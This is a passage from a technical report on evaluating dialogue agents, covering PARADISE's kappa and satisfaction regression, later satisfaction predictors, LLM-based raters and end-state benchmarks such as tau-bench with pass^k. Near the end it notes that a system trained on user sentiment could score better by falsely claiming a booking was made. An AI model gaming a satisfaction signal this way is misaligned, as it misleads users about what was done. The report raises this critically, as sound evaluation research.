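Agent A stays well ahead, but both scores fall, B's more than A's. To compare a $\kappa$ with a published one, an evaluator needs to know which way the other team calculated it.

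Walker and colleagues prefer $\kappa$ to a plain percentage because it can compare agents that do different tasks. It corrects for the chance of a lucky guess, but not for other differences in difficulty, such as noisy lines or complicated requests. It also depends on the mix of tasks. Agent A got the part of day right in 85% of calls, when half the tasks were for the morning and half for the evening. If 90% had been for the morning, $P(E)$ would have been 0.82, and the same 85% would have given a $\kappa$ of only 0.17. For a current agent that handles names, dates and order numbers, lucky guesses are so rare that $\kappa$ and the plain percentage are almost the same.

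### Counting the costs

A cost is anything a conversation should have less of, such as turns, elapsed time, delays or inappropriate replies. The worked example uses two costs, the number of utterances and the number of repair utterances (those that deal with a misunderstanding).

In the sample calls, Walker and colleagues count ten repair utterances for agent A and half of one for agent B. B's caller corrects the city and asks for an evening train in the same sentence, so they assign half of the sentence to each attribute. Only the half assigned to the city counts as repair.

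The definition of a repair affects the count. Agent A's ten repair utterances include the exchange in which it checks that the caller is going to Milano, although it had recognized the city correctly the first time. An evaluator who treated that exchange as routine confirmation would count eight.

### Weighting success against cost

The performance of an agent in a conversation is its success minus its costs, each with a weight:

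$$\text{Performance} = a\,z(\kappa) - \bigl(w_1\,z(c_1) + \dots + w_n\,z(c_n)\bigr) \qquad\qquad z(x)=\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sigma_x}$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the costs, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are their weights, and $a$ is the weight on success. Kappa has a maximum of 1, while a call may contain 50 utterances, so the raw numbers are not comparable. The function $z$ converts each to a Z score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average. In the paper's data, calls average 38.6 utterances with a standard deviation of 18.9, so a call of 23 utterances has a Z score of −0.83.

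PARADISE uses multiple linear regression to find the weights that best predict users' satisfaction ratings. In a hypothetical example from Walker and colleagues, 16 callers, eight for each agent, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6. Ten of the callers have a $\kappa$ of 1. The other six have 0.46 if two of the four values were right, or 0.19 if only one was.

In the first regression, success and repairs are significant predictors and the number of utterances is not. Long calls were mostly calls with many repairs (the correlation is 0.91), so length adds little once the number of repairs is known. The evaluator drops it and runs the regression again, which gives

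$$\text{Performance} = 0.40\,z(\kappa) - 0.78\,z(\text{repairs})$$

This accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction. The table applies it to the average call with each agent.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| Contribution of success | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Contribution of repairs | −0.54 | +0.54 |
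| **Performance** | **−0.44** | **0.44** |

Agent B scores higher although it succeeds less often, because these callers disliked repairs more than they valued success. The two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign because a Z score measures distance from the average of the calls tested, and each agent supplied half the calls. The scores have no absolute meaning, and adding a third agent to the test could change both.

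The ratings alone would have put B first. The evaluator can use the regression to explain why callers preferred it. Once the weights are known, the evaluator can also predict satisfaction with later calls from success and repairs, without sending out more questionnaires.

All of these figures are made up to show the method. Even if they were real, the difference between the agents would miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05 ($p < 0.07$ in a t test), and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend. The example therefore gives no reason to think that callers prefer quick, error-prone agents.

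In the first real trial, corrections took up an average of about two turns per call with agent A and three with agent B, according to Danieli and Gerbino's results. Agent A was therefore better on success and slightly better on corrections, so weights like those above would have favoured it. In the invented data, by contrast, A has nearly three times as many repairs as B. The two papers count corrections differently, so the real calls might also have shown more repairs for A under the PARADISE count. The published figures are not enough to settle this, because Danieli and Gerbino's paper omits the answers to their satisfaction questionnaire.

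### Scoring part of a conversation

A developer may want to compare two ways of correcting a city, independently of the rest of the call. To allow this, Walker and colleagues tag every utterance with the attributes it helps to convey. "Where do you want to leave from?" gets the tag for departure city, and a greeting gets all four tags. The utterances tagged with one attribute make up a subdialogue, which has its own $\kappa$ and costs.

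For corrections of the departure city, they assume that agent A needs six repair utterances on average and agent B 1.38. Using the weights from whole calls, the scores are

$$A:\;0.40\times 0.71-0.78\times 0.72=-0.28 \qquad\quad B:\;0.40\times(-0.71)-0.78\times(-0.94)=0.45$$

so a developer should choose B's way of correcting a city. The same approach lets one experiment test two design choices at once, such as how to confirm a city and how to present the departure time.

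The success terms in this calculation are flawed because they are Z scores based on just two values, one $\kappa$ for each agent. Two values always give Z scores of 0.71 and −0.71, however much the agents differ. An evaluator needs $\kappa$ for many separate callers or strategies before these terms can reflect the size of the difference. The calculation also assumes that whatever makes people satisfied with a whole call matters equally within each part of it. Walker and colleagues say that this assumption needs testing.

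The tagging takes human work, and so do some of the other measurements:

| What the evaluator needs | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | a questionnaire after each call, until the weights are known |
| Number of utterances, elapsed time | logs or recordings |
| Values conveyed | logs, transcripts or a form that the user fills in |
| Attributes each utterance concerns | tagging by hand, or automatic tags that a person corrects |
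| Whether an utterance is a repair | tagging by hand |

Walker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people tagged both attributes and repairs reliably. But the evaluator can eventually drop only the questionnaires from the list. If the performance function includes repairs, a person or a program has to identify them in every new conversation.

### Using the framework on a system with no state

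A system need not contain anything like an AVM to be scored with PARADISE, because the evaluator writes the key and fills in the matrix for each conversation. In a footnote, Walker and colleagues say that the matrix "serves as an evaluation mechanism only", and that they do not claim it determines what an agent does or represents what an utterance means. Dodge and colleagues grouped PARADISE with state-tracking tests, presumably because an AVM looks like a dialogue state, with attributes in place of slots.

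A tracker records what the user has asked for, so it would not record the eight o'clock departure time, which this caller learns from the agent. The matrix includes the time because the evaluator wants to know what both sides found out. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) better classifies PARADISE as a method for estimating user satisfaction.

An evaluator could score a language model with tools on the restaurant booking from the start of this report. The key would be Italian, centre, cheap, four people, Friday, 20:00 and the restaurant's phone number. The evaluator can take the number of people, day and time from the model's last reservation call, look up the restaurant's food, area and price in the database, and find the phone number in the model's reply. If the model booked 19:00 instead, one of the seven values would be wrong. The evaluator doesn't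 need a belief state or a probe, and doesn't have to ask the model to write down what it has understood.

The evaluator can also ask the user. In *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, Walker, Hindle and colleagues had people phone a system that read out their email and find details such as the time and place of a meeting. The callers then entered what they had learned in a web form, and the researchers compared the entries with an answer key. This approach works for any system, and even for conversations between people. Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues (2011) applied it to such conversations in *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*.

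These sources can disagree. If the model tells the user that the table is booked for eight but sends seven to the reservation tool, the user's form matches the key but the tool call does not. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which one counts. What the user learned is the better test for a service that gives information, while the tool call is the better test for one that makes bookings. Later benchmarks go further and check the database itself.

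Dodge and colleagues were partly right, because PARADISE does need precisely defined goals. Without them, nobody can write a key. In a laboratory, the evaluator knows the goals because they assign the tasks. When real customers phone with their own requests, someone has to judge from the conversation what each customer wanted and whether they got it. A chat about films has no list of facts that the user and system must exchange, so the success term has nothing to measure.

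### Where the framework is weak

The evaluator has to list the attributes in advance, and $\kappa$ doesn't measure anything outside the list. An agent that books the right table but also signs the user up for a newsletter gets a perfect $\kappa$. Open-ended values are less of a problem, since Walker and colleagues use whichever ones appear in the data. But a key with one fixed answer can be too strict. The caller in the sample task wants an evening train, and the key lists 8 pm. If there is also a train at six, an agent that offers it has met the request but is still marked wrong on a quarter of the values. In a similar case, the key in the email study included alternatives, so that a caller could find a message by its sender or its subject.

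$\kappa$ also weights all attributes equally, as slot accuracy does, so a wrong phone number counts as much as a wrong day. It gives no credit for a better solution either, a limitation that Walker and colleagues point out. An agent that suggests an express train scores no higher than one that suggests a slow train, and may score lower overall if explaining the choice takes extra turns. They suggest using either a version of $\kappa$ that allows for degrees of agreement or a success measure designed for the task. The second option is simple because the rest of the procedure does not depend on how the evaluator measures success.

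The performance function adds its terms together, so low costs can make up for failure. In the invented data, one caller to agent A got all four values right after 36 repair utterances, and one caller to agent B got only one value right after 18. The successful call scores −0.82 and the failed one −0.61. With these weights, about 15 repair utterances cancel out the difference between one correct value and four.

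This is not absurd as a prediction of satisfaction, since both callers gave a rating of 2. But it is hard to defend as a measure of whether the agent is fit for use, because the second caller may well board the wrong train. Walker and colleagues allow that real data might require a different formula, with terms for how success and cost interact. For an agent that moves money or changes bookings, an evaluator should report success separately, regardless of the regression's result. The regression can also predict outcomes other than satisfaction. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), for instance, extends the approach to whether customers buy.

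Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006), in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, warn that when two predictors have a correlation above 0.7, small changes in the data can shift the weights a great deal, so the evaluator should remove one of the predictors before calculating the weights. In the worked example, the correlation between utterances and repairs is well above that limit, so dropping the number of utterances was sensible. This does not mean that callers do not mind long calls, because we cannot separate their dislike of length from their dislike of repairs with these data.

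A weight also depends on how much its factor varied. If every caller succeeds, $\kappa$ is the same for all of them and cannot explain why some are happier than others, however much they care about success. Hajdinjak and Mihelič came close to this when they had a person do the speech understanding for a weather service. $\kappa$ averaged 0.94 in one experiment and 0.98 in another, and was a weaker predictor of satisfaction than usual. An evaluator of a very reliable system could easily mistake a low weight for a sign that success is unimportant.

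For these reasons, weights from one system may be wrong for another. Walker and colleagues advise caution about reusing a performance function, and recommend estimating it again across many tasks and strategies to see which factors stay important. Hajdinjak and Mihelič ran two experiments with different dialogue managers for the same weather service, and the functions for satisfaction with the dialogue manager had no predictor in common. Differences between users matter too. Deriu and colleagues report a later test in which a function fitted to novices explained only 4% of the variation in experienced users' ratings.

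## Predicting user satisfaction after PARADISE

The 1997 PARADISE paper used an invented example. Researchers later fitted functions to users' ratings of real systems and tested how well the results applied to other systems and other people.

### Train times and travel plans

TOOT gave callers train times over the phone. In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan had 20 people new to such systems make four calls each. Half of them could say "change strategy" when a call went badly, for example to make TOOT ask narrower questions or repeat back what it had heard. After each call, the users answered eight questions, such as whether TOOT had understood them and whether they would use it regularly. The answers added up to a satisfaction score from 8 to 40.

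Users who could change the strategy found the right train in 80% of calls, compared with 55% for the others, and their average satisfaction was 31.6 compared with 26.7. Across all 80 calls, the best function was

$$\text{Satisfaction} = 0.45\,z(\text{recognition}) + 0.33\,z(\text{success}) - 0.14\,z(\text{elapsed time})$$

where $z$ is again the Z score. The function accounted for 55% of the variation in satisfaction. Time had the smallest weight, which led Litman and Pan to question the common assumption that efficiency is central to performance. The weight on recognition is partly built in, because one of the eight questions asked whether the system had understood the user.

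The DARPA Communicator programme, funded by the US defence research agency, allowed a much larger test. In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Walker, Passonneau and Boland analysed calls made in 2000 to nine travel-planning systems. Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues describe the 2001 evaluation in *DARPA Communicator*. It ran for six months with eight systems, and in more than half of the calls, people were planning real trips.

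| | TOOT | Communicator 2000 | Communicator 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 80 | 662 | 1,242 |
| Weight on task success | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Weight on speech recognition | 0.45 | 0.17 | −0.17 (on errors) |
| Weight on the length of the call | −0.14 | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Weight on the length of system turns | – | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained | 55% | 37% | 27% |

The 2001 function also had a weight of −0.15 on the number of times the caller and the system talked over each other, and a very small weight on the length of the caller's turns.

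Task success, recognition and time matter in all three functions, but their order changes. The positive weight on long system turns is odd, since few people enjoy listening to a machine talk. Both Communicator teams suspected that long turns were a sign of progress, because the systems talked longest when they presented flights. The 2000 team tested this by replacing turn length with the amount of speech about flights, but the new measure was not a significant predictor and the fit got worse. In 2001, removing turn length made task completion the strongest predictor, which fits the teams' explanation, but the variation explained fell from 27% to 19%. A developer who lengthened system turns because of this weight would have no good reason to expect happier callers.

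The 2000 team also had a program tag each system utterance by its purpose, such as quoting a price or asking about the return journey. Adding counts of these tags raised the variation explained from 37% to 42%. Walker and colleagues think many of these tags showed how far a call had progressed. A system that asks about the return journey has usually understood the outward one, and a caller who got that far is likely to be less annoyed than one whose destination the system never understood. Recording only whether the caller completed a trip misses this difference.

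### Using a function on new systems and new users

Walker, Kamm and Litman (2000), in *Towards developing general models of usability with PARADISE*, combined TOOT with an email system, ELVIS, and a voice-dialling system, ANNIE. According to Deriu and colleagues, a function fitted to ELVIS explained 42% of the variation in user satisfaction in its own training data, 55% on TOOT and 36% on ANNIE. These results are encouraging, but in the same tests the function for novices failed almost completely on experienced users.

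Later results were worse. Engelbrecht and Möller (2007), in *Pragmatic Usage of Linear Regression Models for the Prediction of User Judgments*, fitted functions to 84 dialogues with a smart-home system and 197 with a restaurant guide. When they predicted each user's ratings with a function fitted to the other users, the variation explained fell from 58% to 20% for the smart home, and from 47% to 24% for the restaurant guide.

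But the same functions predicted group averages well. In the smart-home experiment, where the researchers deliberately added recognition errors, real and predicted ratings both dropped quickly once the system recognized fewer than 73% of words correctly. In the restaurant experiment, the functions reproduced the low ratings for a synthetic voice, but not the difference between two recorded human voices. Some users rate more generously than others, and averaging removes much of this noise.

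An evaluator might therefore use a function to compare versions of a system, even if it predicts the rating of any one conversation poorly. The test was fairly easy, however, because the users left out of the fitting had tried the same versions as the users included in it. It doesn't show that the function would accurately predict the average rating of a version that nobody had rated.

Engelbrecht, Ketabdar and Möller, in *Improving Cross Database Prediction of Dialogue Quality Using Mixture of Experts*, tried to make prediction more general by combining models trained on three collections of dialogues. They grouped the ratings as below fair, fair or above fair. One type of model, trained only on 45 calls to transport services, had a correlation of −0.24 with the ratings across all three collections. Training on all three together gave 0.42 or 0.46, depending on the type of model, and the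 best combinations reached only 0.47. Engelbrecht and colleagues judged the results still too low for practical use.

### Kappa, normalisation and outliers

Some of the difficulty comes from how researchers fit the functions. Hajdinjak and Mihelič argue that speech recognition affects satisfaction so strongly that it hides the effects of everything else. In their weather-service experiments, a person did the speech understanding, and other predictors emerged. In the first experiment, where the person also managed the dialogue, the strongest predictor was how often the service had no data to offer, with a weight of −0.69. In the second, where a program managed the dialogue, the strongest was the share of system turns spent checking earlier information, with a weight of −0.30, while $\kappa$ had a weight of only 0.18.

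They also found that published descriptions of the method included normalising the predictors but did not mention that satisfaction needs normalising too. A function fitted to normalised satisfaction scores predicts a Z score, so the evaluator has to multiply by the scores' original standard deviation and add their mean to get back to the survey's scale.

Hajdinjak and Mihelič say that converting normalized predictions back to the original satisfaction scale makes the predictions more accurate, but this only changes how the error is expressed. Suppose the average satisfaction is 30, one user gives 33, and the function predicts 31.5. The error of 1.5 points is 4.5% of the user's score but half of the user's distance from the average.

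An evaluator who applies an old function to a new system has to normalise with the means and standard deviations from the original data. If the evaluator recalculates the means from the new system's conversations, the system's average predicted score will be zero, however good or bad the system is.

Published figures for variation explained can also overstate how well a function predicts satisfaction, because researchers commonly remove outliers, while real users include unusual ones. After Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about 10% of their observations as outliers, their functions for overall satisfaction explained 58% and 26% of the variation, compared with 44% and 18% when all observations were included.

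Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Hone and Graham's objection that adding up the survey's eight answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing. The questions cover rather different matters, such as whether the synthetic voice is easy to understand and whether the system behaves as expected. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest adding up only the answers that concern the part of the system under study.

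### A rating for every exchange

A rating at the end of a call cannot show where the call went wrong, and it comes too late to transfer a struggling caller to a human operator. Several groups therefore tried to estimate satisfaction after each exchange. Deriu and colleagues describe these groups' results.

Engelbrecht and colleagues (2009) had users rate their satisfaction after every turn by pressing a number from 1 to 5. They trained a hidden Markov model, in which each rating depends on the latest events and the previous rating. Some of its inputs needed labelling by hand, so it could not run during a call. Higashinaka and colleagues (2010) used experts' ratings instead, and gave their models only the dialogue acts, labels for what each utterance does, such as asking or confirming. The experts agreed poorly with one another, and the models did only slightly better than chance.

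Hara and colleagues, also in 2010, trained a model on short sequences of dialogue acts but used one satisfaction rating for the whole conversation. The sequences were evidently far more useful for predicting task success than satisfaction. The model predicted whether the task had succeeded 94.7% of the time, but chose the correct satisfaction rating from six categories only 34.4% of the time.

Interaction Quality, which Schmitt and Ultes set out fully in 2015, was more successful. Several experts rate every exchange, and a model is trained to predict the median of their ratings. The data came from Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times. Schmitt, Schatz and Minker used an earlier version in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*. They computed 52 features of each exchange automatically and trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier,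 to choose one of five ratings. Its recall, the share of exchanges with a given rating that it classified correctly, averaged 61.6% over the five ratings. Guessing would average 20%.

In the 2015 work, the experts' ratings of laboratory calls had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the ratings users gave during those calls. The experts' ratings of 200 calls from the public correlated with one another at 0.72. The table gives the Spearman correlations between models' predictions and each kind of rating.

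| Features | Experts, public calls | Experts, laboratory calls | Users, laboratory calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the speech recogniser only | 0.753 | 0.811 | 0.625 |
| All automatic features | 0.776 | 0.856 | 0.668 |
| Plus emotions, labelled by hand | 0.785 | 0.856 | 0.669 |
| Plus the user's age, gender and similar details | – | 0.888 | 0.741 |

A model trained on experts' ratings of laboratory calls predicted users' ratings with a correlation of 0.667, almost the same as the 0.668 for a model trained on the users' own ratings. For this service, an evaluator could have paid a few experts to rate the calls instead of asking every user to press rating buttons throughout the call. Adding details about the users improved the predictions of their ratings considerably, which suggests that people judged similar exchanges differently.

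### What an end-to-end system no longer supplies

The speech recogniser's features alone gave most of the accuracy in these results, but many end-to-end systems don't have one. The same is true of several other predictors from this period.

| Predictor | Where it came from | In an end-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
| Words recognised, rejected utterances | speech recogniser, sometimes with checks by hand | lost if users type or the model processes sound directly |
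| Whether the system interpreted an utterance correctly | output of language understanding | lost |
| Slots left unfilled or filled wrongly | state tracker, compared with the user's goal | lost |
| Confirmations, parts of the task reached | the system's dialogue acts or fixed sentences | a person or a program has to tag them |
| Turns, elapsed time, length of replies | logs | available |
| Task success | the evaluator's success key | available for assigned tasks |

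An evaluator could run a separate speech recogniser on the recordings. Its errors would show which calls were hard to hear, but not what the end-to-end system misrecognised.

Tagging has become harder too. The program in the 2000 Communicator evaluation tagged system utterances with 100% accuracy because each system had only a few ways of expressing the same thing, whereas a language model can phrase it in many ways. In a 2026 study of a coding assistant, average agreement between people labelling turns by hand was only $\kappa = 0.32$ on their first attempt, rising to 0.84 on their second.

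Misunderstandings are still visible in the conversation. If a booking agent offers a table at seven and the user replies "No, I said eight", an evaluator can see the problem without a recogniser or a state tracker.

### Predicting satisfaction from the text

Weiwei Sun and colleagues wanted simulated users that could also express satisfaction (*Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, 2021). They collected 6,800 dialogues from several domains, including online shopping and film recommendation, and had annotators rate every user turn and every whole dialogue on a five-level scale. Neural networks applied to the text predicted these ratings better than methods based on hand-picked features. Because the annotators were reading the conversations afterwards, a model trained on their ratings learns to predict how satisfied a user appears to be.

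SPUR, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a large language model to estimate satisfaction and give reasons for the estimate. The model derives one list of criteria for satisfaction and another for dissatisfaction from conversations with known ratings, then scores new conversations against both lists. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* includes a SPUR-style baseline that prompts the model to name the matching criteria, choose "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", state its confidence and give a one-sentence reason. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) subtracts SPUR's dissatisfaction score from its satisfaction score and uses the result, which ranges from −100 to 100, to study what happens when a user and a model have different levels of expertise.

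SPUR seems less suited to single turns. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reports that SPUR, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all predicted satisfaction relatively poorly at that level, even with three examples in the prompt. The paper's own method, PRAISE, did better on most measures and datasets. It scores each user utterance against a list of short descriptions, such as "User acknowledges the assistant's helpfulness explicitly". An evaluator can read these descriptions and see that some are shallow. One treats "thank you" as a sign of satisfaction, although many people say it even when they have not been helped. A method that relies on the user's reaction also cannot judge a reply before the user has answered it.

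Asking a language model directly how satisfied the user was can work very badly. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), this method did worse than always predicting the average rating from the training data, which had a root mean square error of 0.82 points. Even after the researchers adjusted the model's answers to each human judge's habits, the answers explained only 5–10% of the variation in the ratings. The share of factually correct sentences predicted satisfaction no better.

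*LLM-Rubric* instead asks a language model eight narrower questions about the conversation and learns how to combine the answers into a prediction of satisfaction. This roughly halved the error and explained about three quarters of the variation. The method closely resembles PARADISE but uses these answers in place of recognition scores and call lengths. It requires human ratings for training but no dialogue state.

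Researchers still use direct scores on real conversations. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had a DeepSeek reasoning model rate replies to programmers from 1 to 5. People then reviewed the scores and looked for thanks or complaints in the programmers' next messages. This check helps catch obvious mistakes, but it cannot show what a programmer thought if they left without replying. The poor results in *LLM-Rubric* come from a different model and task, so evaluators who want to use direct scores should first compare them with some user ratings.

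### Satisfied with a wrong answer

In August 2026, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues presented *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, a PARADISE study of GitHub Copilot CLI. Programmers used this current command-line product to judge whether a medical records program met requirements drawn from US health privacy law. Two experts had already worked out the correct verdicts and the relevant places in the code.

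Copilot's verdicts had an F1 score of only 0.38. Only 15% of the code locations it cited were correct, and it found 14% of the correct locations. Yet the programmers' average agreement was about 3.3, on a scale where 3 meant "agree" and 4 meant "strongly agree". One participant strongly agreed even when Copilot cited code for resetting passwords for a requirement about creating them.

The researchers then fitted a satisfaction function to 32 of the conversations:

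$$\text{Satisfaction} = -0.58\,z(\text{words per reply}) - 0.49\,z(\text{informative turns}) + 0.42\,z(\text{proactive turns})$$

The final regression does not include task success, so Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues conclude that it did not predict satisfaction. The regression is weak evidence for this. They started with 21 possible predictors and removed them one at a time, and task success was the last one removed, with a p-value of 0.134. With so few conversations, a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. An early version with 20 predictors explained 73% of the variation in satisfaction, but 20 columns of random numbers would explain about 65% on average.

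The second term is also ambiguous because the number of informative turns had a correlation of 0.98 with the total number of turns. The researchers read the term as a dislike of "information-dumping", but users may have disliked long conversations, or had long conversations because something was already going wrong.

The comparison between agreement and accuracy is much stronger evidence that satisfaction can diverge from success. The programmers were asking about things they could not easily check. In the Communicator tests, a caller could usually notice when the system had the wrong city, which may be why success had a large weight there. Longer system turns were associated with higher satisfaction in 2001, but longer replies were associated with lower satisfaction in 2026, so applying the old function to Copilot would have predicted this effect in the wrong direction.

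Satisfaction can also depend on things a success key does not cover. Passonneau and colleagues found that success and costs alone predicted satisfaction poorly even in calls between library users and human librarians. Overlapping speech in the parts of a call unrelated to the task was somewhat predictive, presumably because it reflected rapport. In the 2001 Communicator function, however, overlaps between the caller and the system had a negative weight.

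A further problem for deployed services is that most users never rate them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users leave a rating. The service then gets nine good ratings and ten bad ones. A predictor trained on those ratings will predict far more dissatisfaction than there is, and it may learn little about users who never respond. The Communicator evaluation avoided much of this problem by recruiting callers and asking them to complete a survey after each call, but that costs money that automatic prediction was supposed to save.

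Some developers also use estimates of satisfaction to train the system. Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021), in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, list several examples, including a chatbot called Happybot that learned from a program's estimate of the user's sentiment. They also discuss a conversation in which the user's mood may have dipped because a restaurant was fully booked. The system did nothing wrong, but training on sentiment would penalise it for delivering bad news. A system that falsely claimed to have made the booking would get a better score because the user would thank it.

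Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues similarly warn about their own function: "Do not optimize an agent against this function." They expect this optimization to make wrong answers more convincing rather than less common. Adding task success to the reward would help only if the evaluator measured it independently of what the user believed, for example by checking the restaurant's database for the booking.

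## Checking what the conversation changed

An evaluator with access to the restaurant's database can check whether a booking exists after a conversation, without needing the user's opinion or a dialogue state. In an end-state check, the evaluator starts every test from the same copy of the database, lets the system and the user talk, and then compares the database with the expected result. End-state checks are now the main replacement for tracker scores in task-oriented dialogue.

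The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark), which the company Sierra released in June 2024. It has two settings, an online shop and an airline (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). The system under test, called the agent, is a language model that uses tools to handle customers' requests.

### One task, step by step

In one of the shop tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy document allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't make both the return and the exchange.

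A language model plays Mei. Its instructions, which the agent never sees, tell it to mention both requests together, to choose whichever saves more money if only one is possible, and to ask how much each would save. They add that Mei is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has the policy document and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A successful conversation could go like this:

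1. Mei states both requests.
2. The agent looks up her order and the prices of the other pet beds and chairs.
3. It explains that it can do only one of the two things, and that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Mei chooses the return and, when the agent asks, confirms it.
5. The agent calls the return tool with her order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
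6. Mei has nothing more to ask, and the model playing her ends the conversation.

A program then calculates the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database and 0 otherwise. The task's annotation lists the changes a correct agent would make, here the single return. The factor $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

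An agent that returns the bottle but tells Mei she will save "about $54" therefore scores 0. An agent that makes the exchange instead also scores 0, however clearly it explains the amounts. Lookups don't affect the result, and the agent can word its messages as it likes.

This check only works if each task has exactly one correct final database. If an instruction leaves out how the customer wants to pay, the simulated customer might choose a credit card in one run and another payment method in the next. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on it, read the conversation, and tightened the wording until they found no ambiguity. They ran every shop task more than 40 times to look for remaining problems. They acknowledge that relying on one model for this may have biased the tasks.

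### A stricter version of PARADISE's key

τ-bench's goal database and list of required outputs serve the same purpose as PARADISE's attribute value matrix, which lists what each side has to find out. The database reflects what the agent learns, and the list contains what the customer has to learn. Neither method requires the system to report a dialogue state, and both ignore how the conversation reached its goal.

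τ-bench is stricter in two ways. A restaurant booking for seven instead of eight, which gets only one value wrong in a PARADISE key, fails an end-state check outright. The comparison also covers the whole database, so it can catch the unwanted newsletter subscription that $\kappa$ ignores, provided the mailing list is part of the database. An agent that books seven o'clock and then moves the booking to eight passes, while one that makes a second booking and leaves the first in place does not.

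τ-bench, however, has no equivalent of PARADISE's costs. It limits the agent to 30 actions per task, but within that limit a long, repetitive conversation scores the same as a short one.

A failed check also doesn't show what went wrong. To find out, Yao and colleagues read 40 failed conversations between GPT-4o and the shop's customers. Four failures came from mistakes in the customers' instructions. In about 55% of the other 36, the agent put a wrong value in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it misapplied the shop's rules, and in 19% it handled only part of the request.

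An evaluator can learn more by changing the set-up and repeating the check. When the researchers removed the policy document, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks and from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so a good score there is weak evidence that an agent reads and follows a policy.

### Succeeding every time

Two customers with the same request should get the same result. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task several times and introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all $k$ independent attempts, averaged over tasks.

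If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, it succeeds $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, only that the agent succeeded in $c$ of $n$ attempts. Using $(c/n)^k$ would give too high an answer on average. Instead, the evaluator considers every way of choosing $k$ of the $n$ attempts. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such choices, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. Any particular choice has probability $p^k$ of containing only successes, so the share of choices that do is right on average:

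$$\text{pass}^k = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-\underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{mean}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The similar-looking pass@k comes from tests of code generation, and is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a task with three successes in four attempts, the two measures give:

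| $k$ | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 0/1 = 0 | 1 |

Pass@k suits code generation because a programmer can generate four versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. It suits a booking agent less well, because the agent gets one attempt per customer and every failure affects a customer.

If the true value of $p$ is 0.75, the agent would succeed four times in a row 32% of the time, even though the estimate in the last row is zero. Estimates for a single task are very rough, so the average needs many tasks.

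pass^k also separates agents that have the same average. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both have a pass^1 of 0.5, but pass^4 is 0.5 for the first agent and only 0.06 for the other.

In 2024, the best model on τ-bench was GPT-4o, with a pass^1 of 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. These figures are dated, but newer benchmarks show the same kind of drop. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a Microsoft system with 507 business tasks and end-state checks, and reports pass^20. The *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, a benchmark for in-car assistants, reports pass^3. The last column of the table gives the single-attempt rate to the power $k$, which is what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

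| Benchmark | Model | One attempt | $k$ | pass^k | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 8 | under 25% | 2% |
| Thinkingbox | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 20 | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Thinkingbox | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 20 | 17.6% | 0.001% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 3 | 53% | 31% |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 3 | 58% | 30% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 65% | 3 | 54% | 27% |

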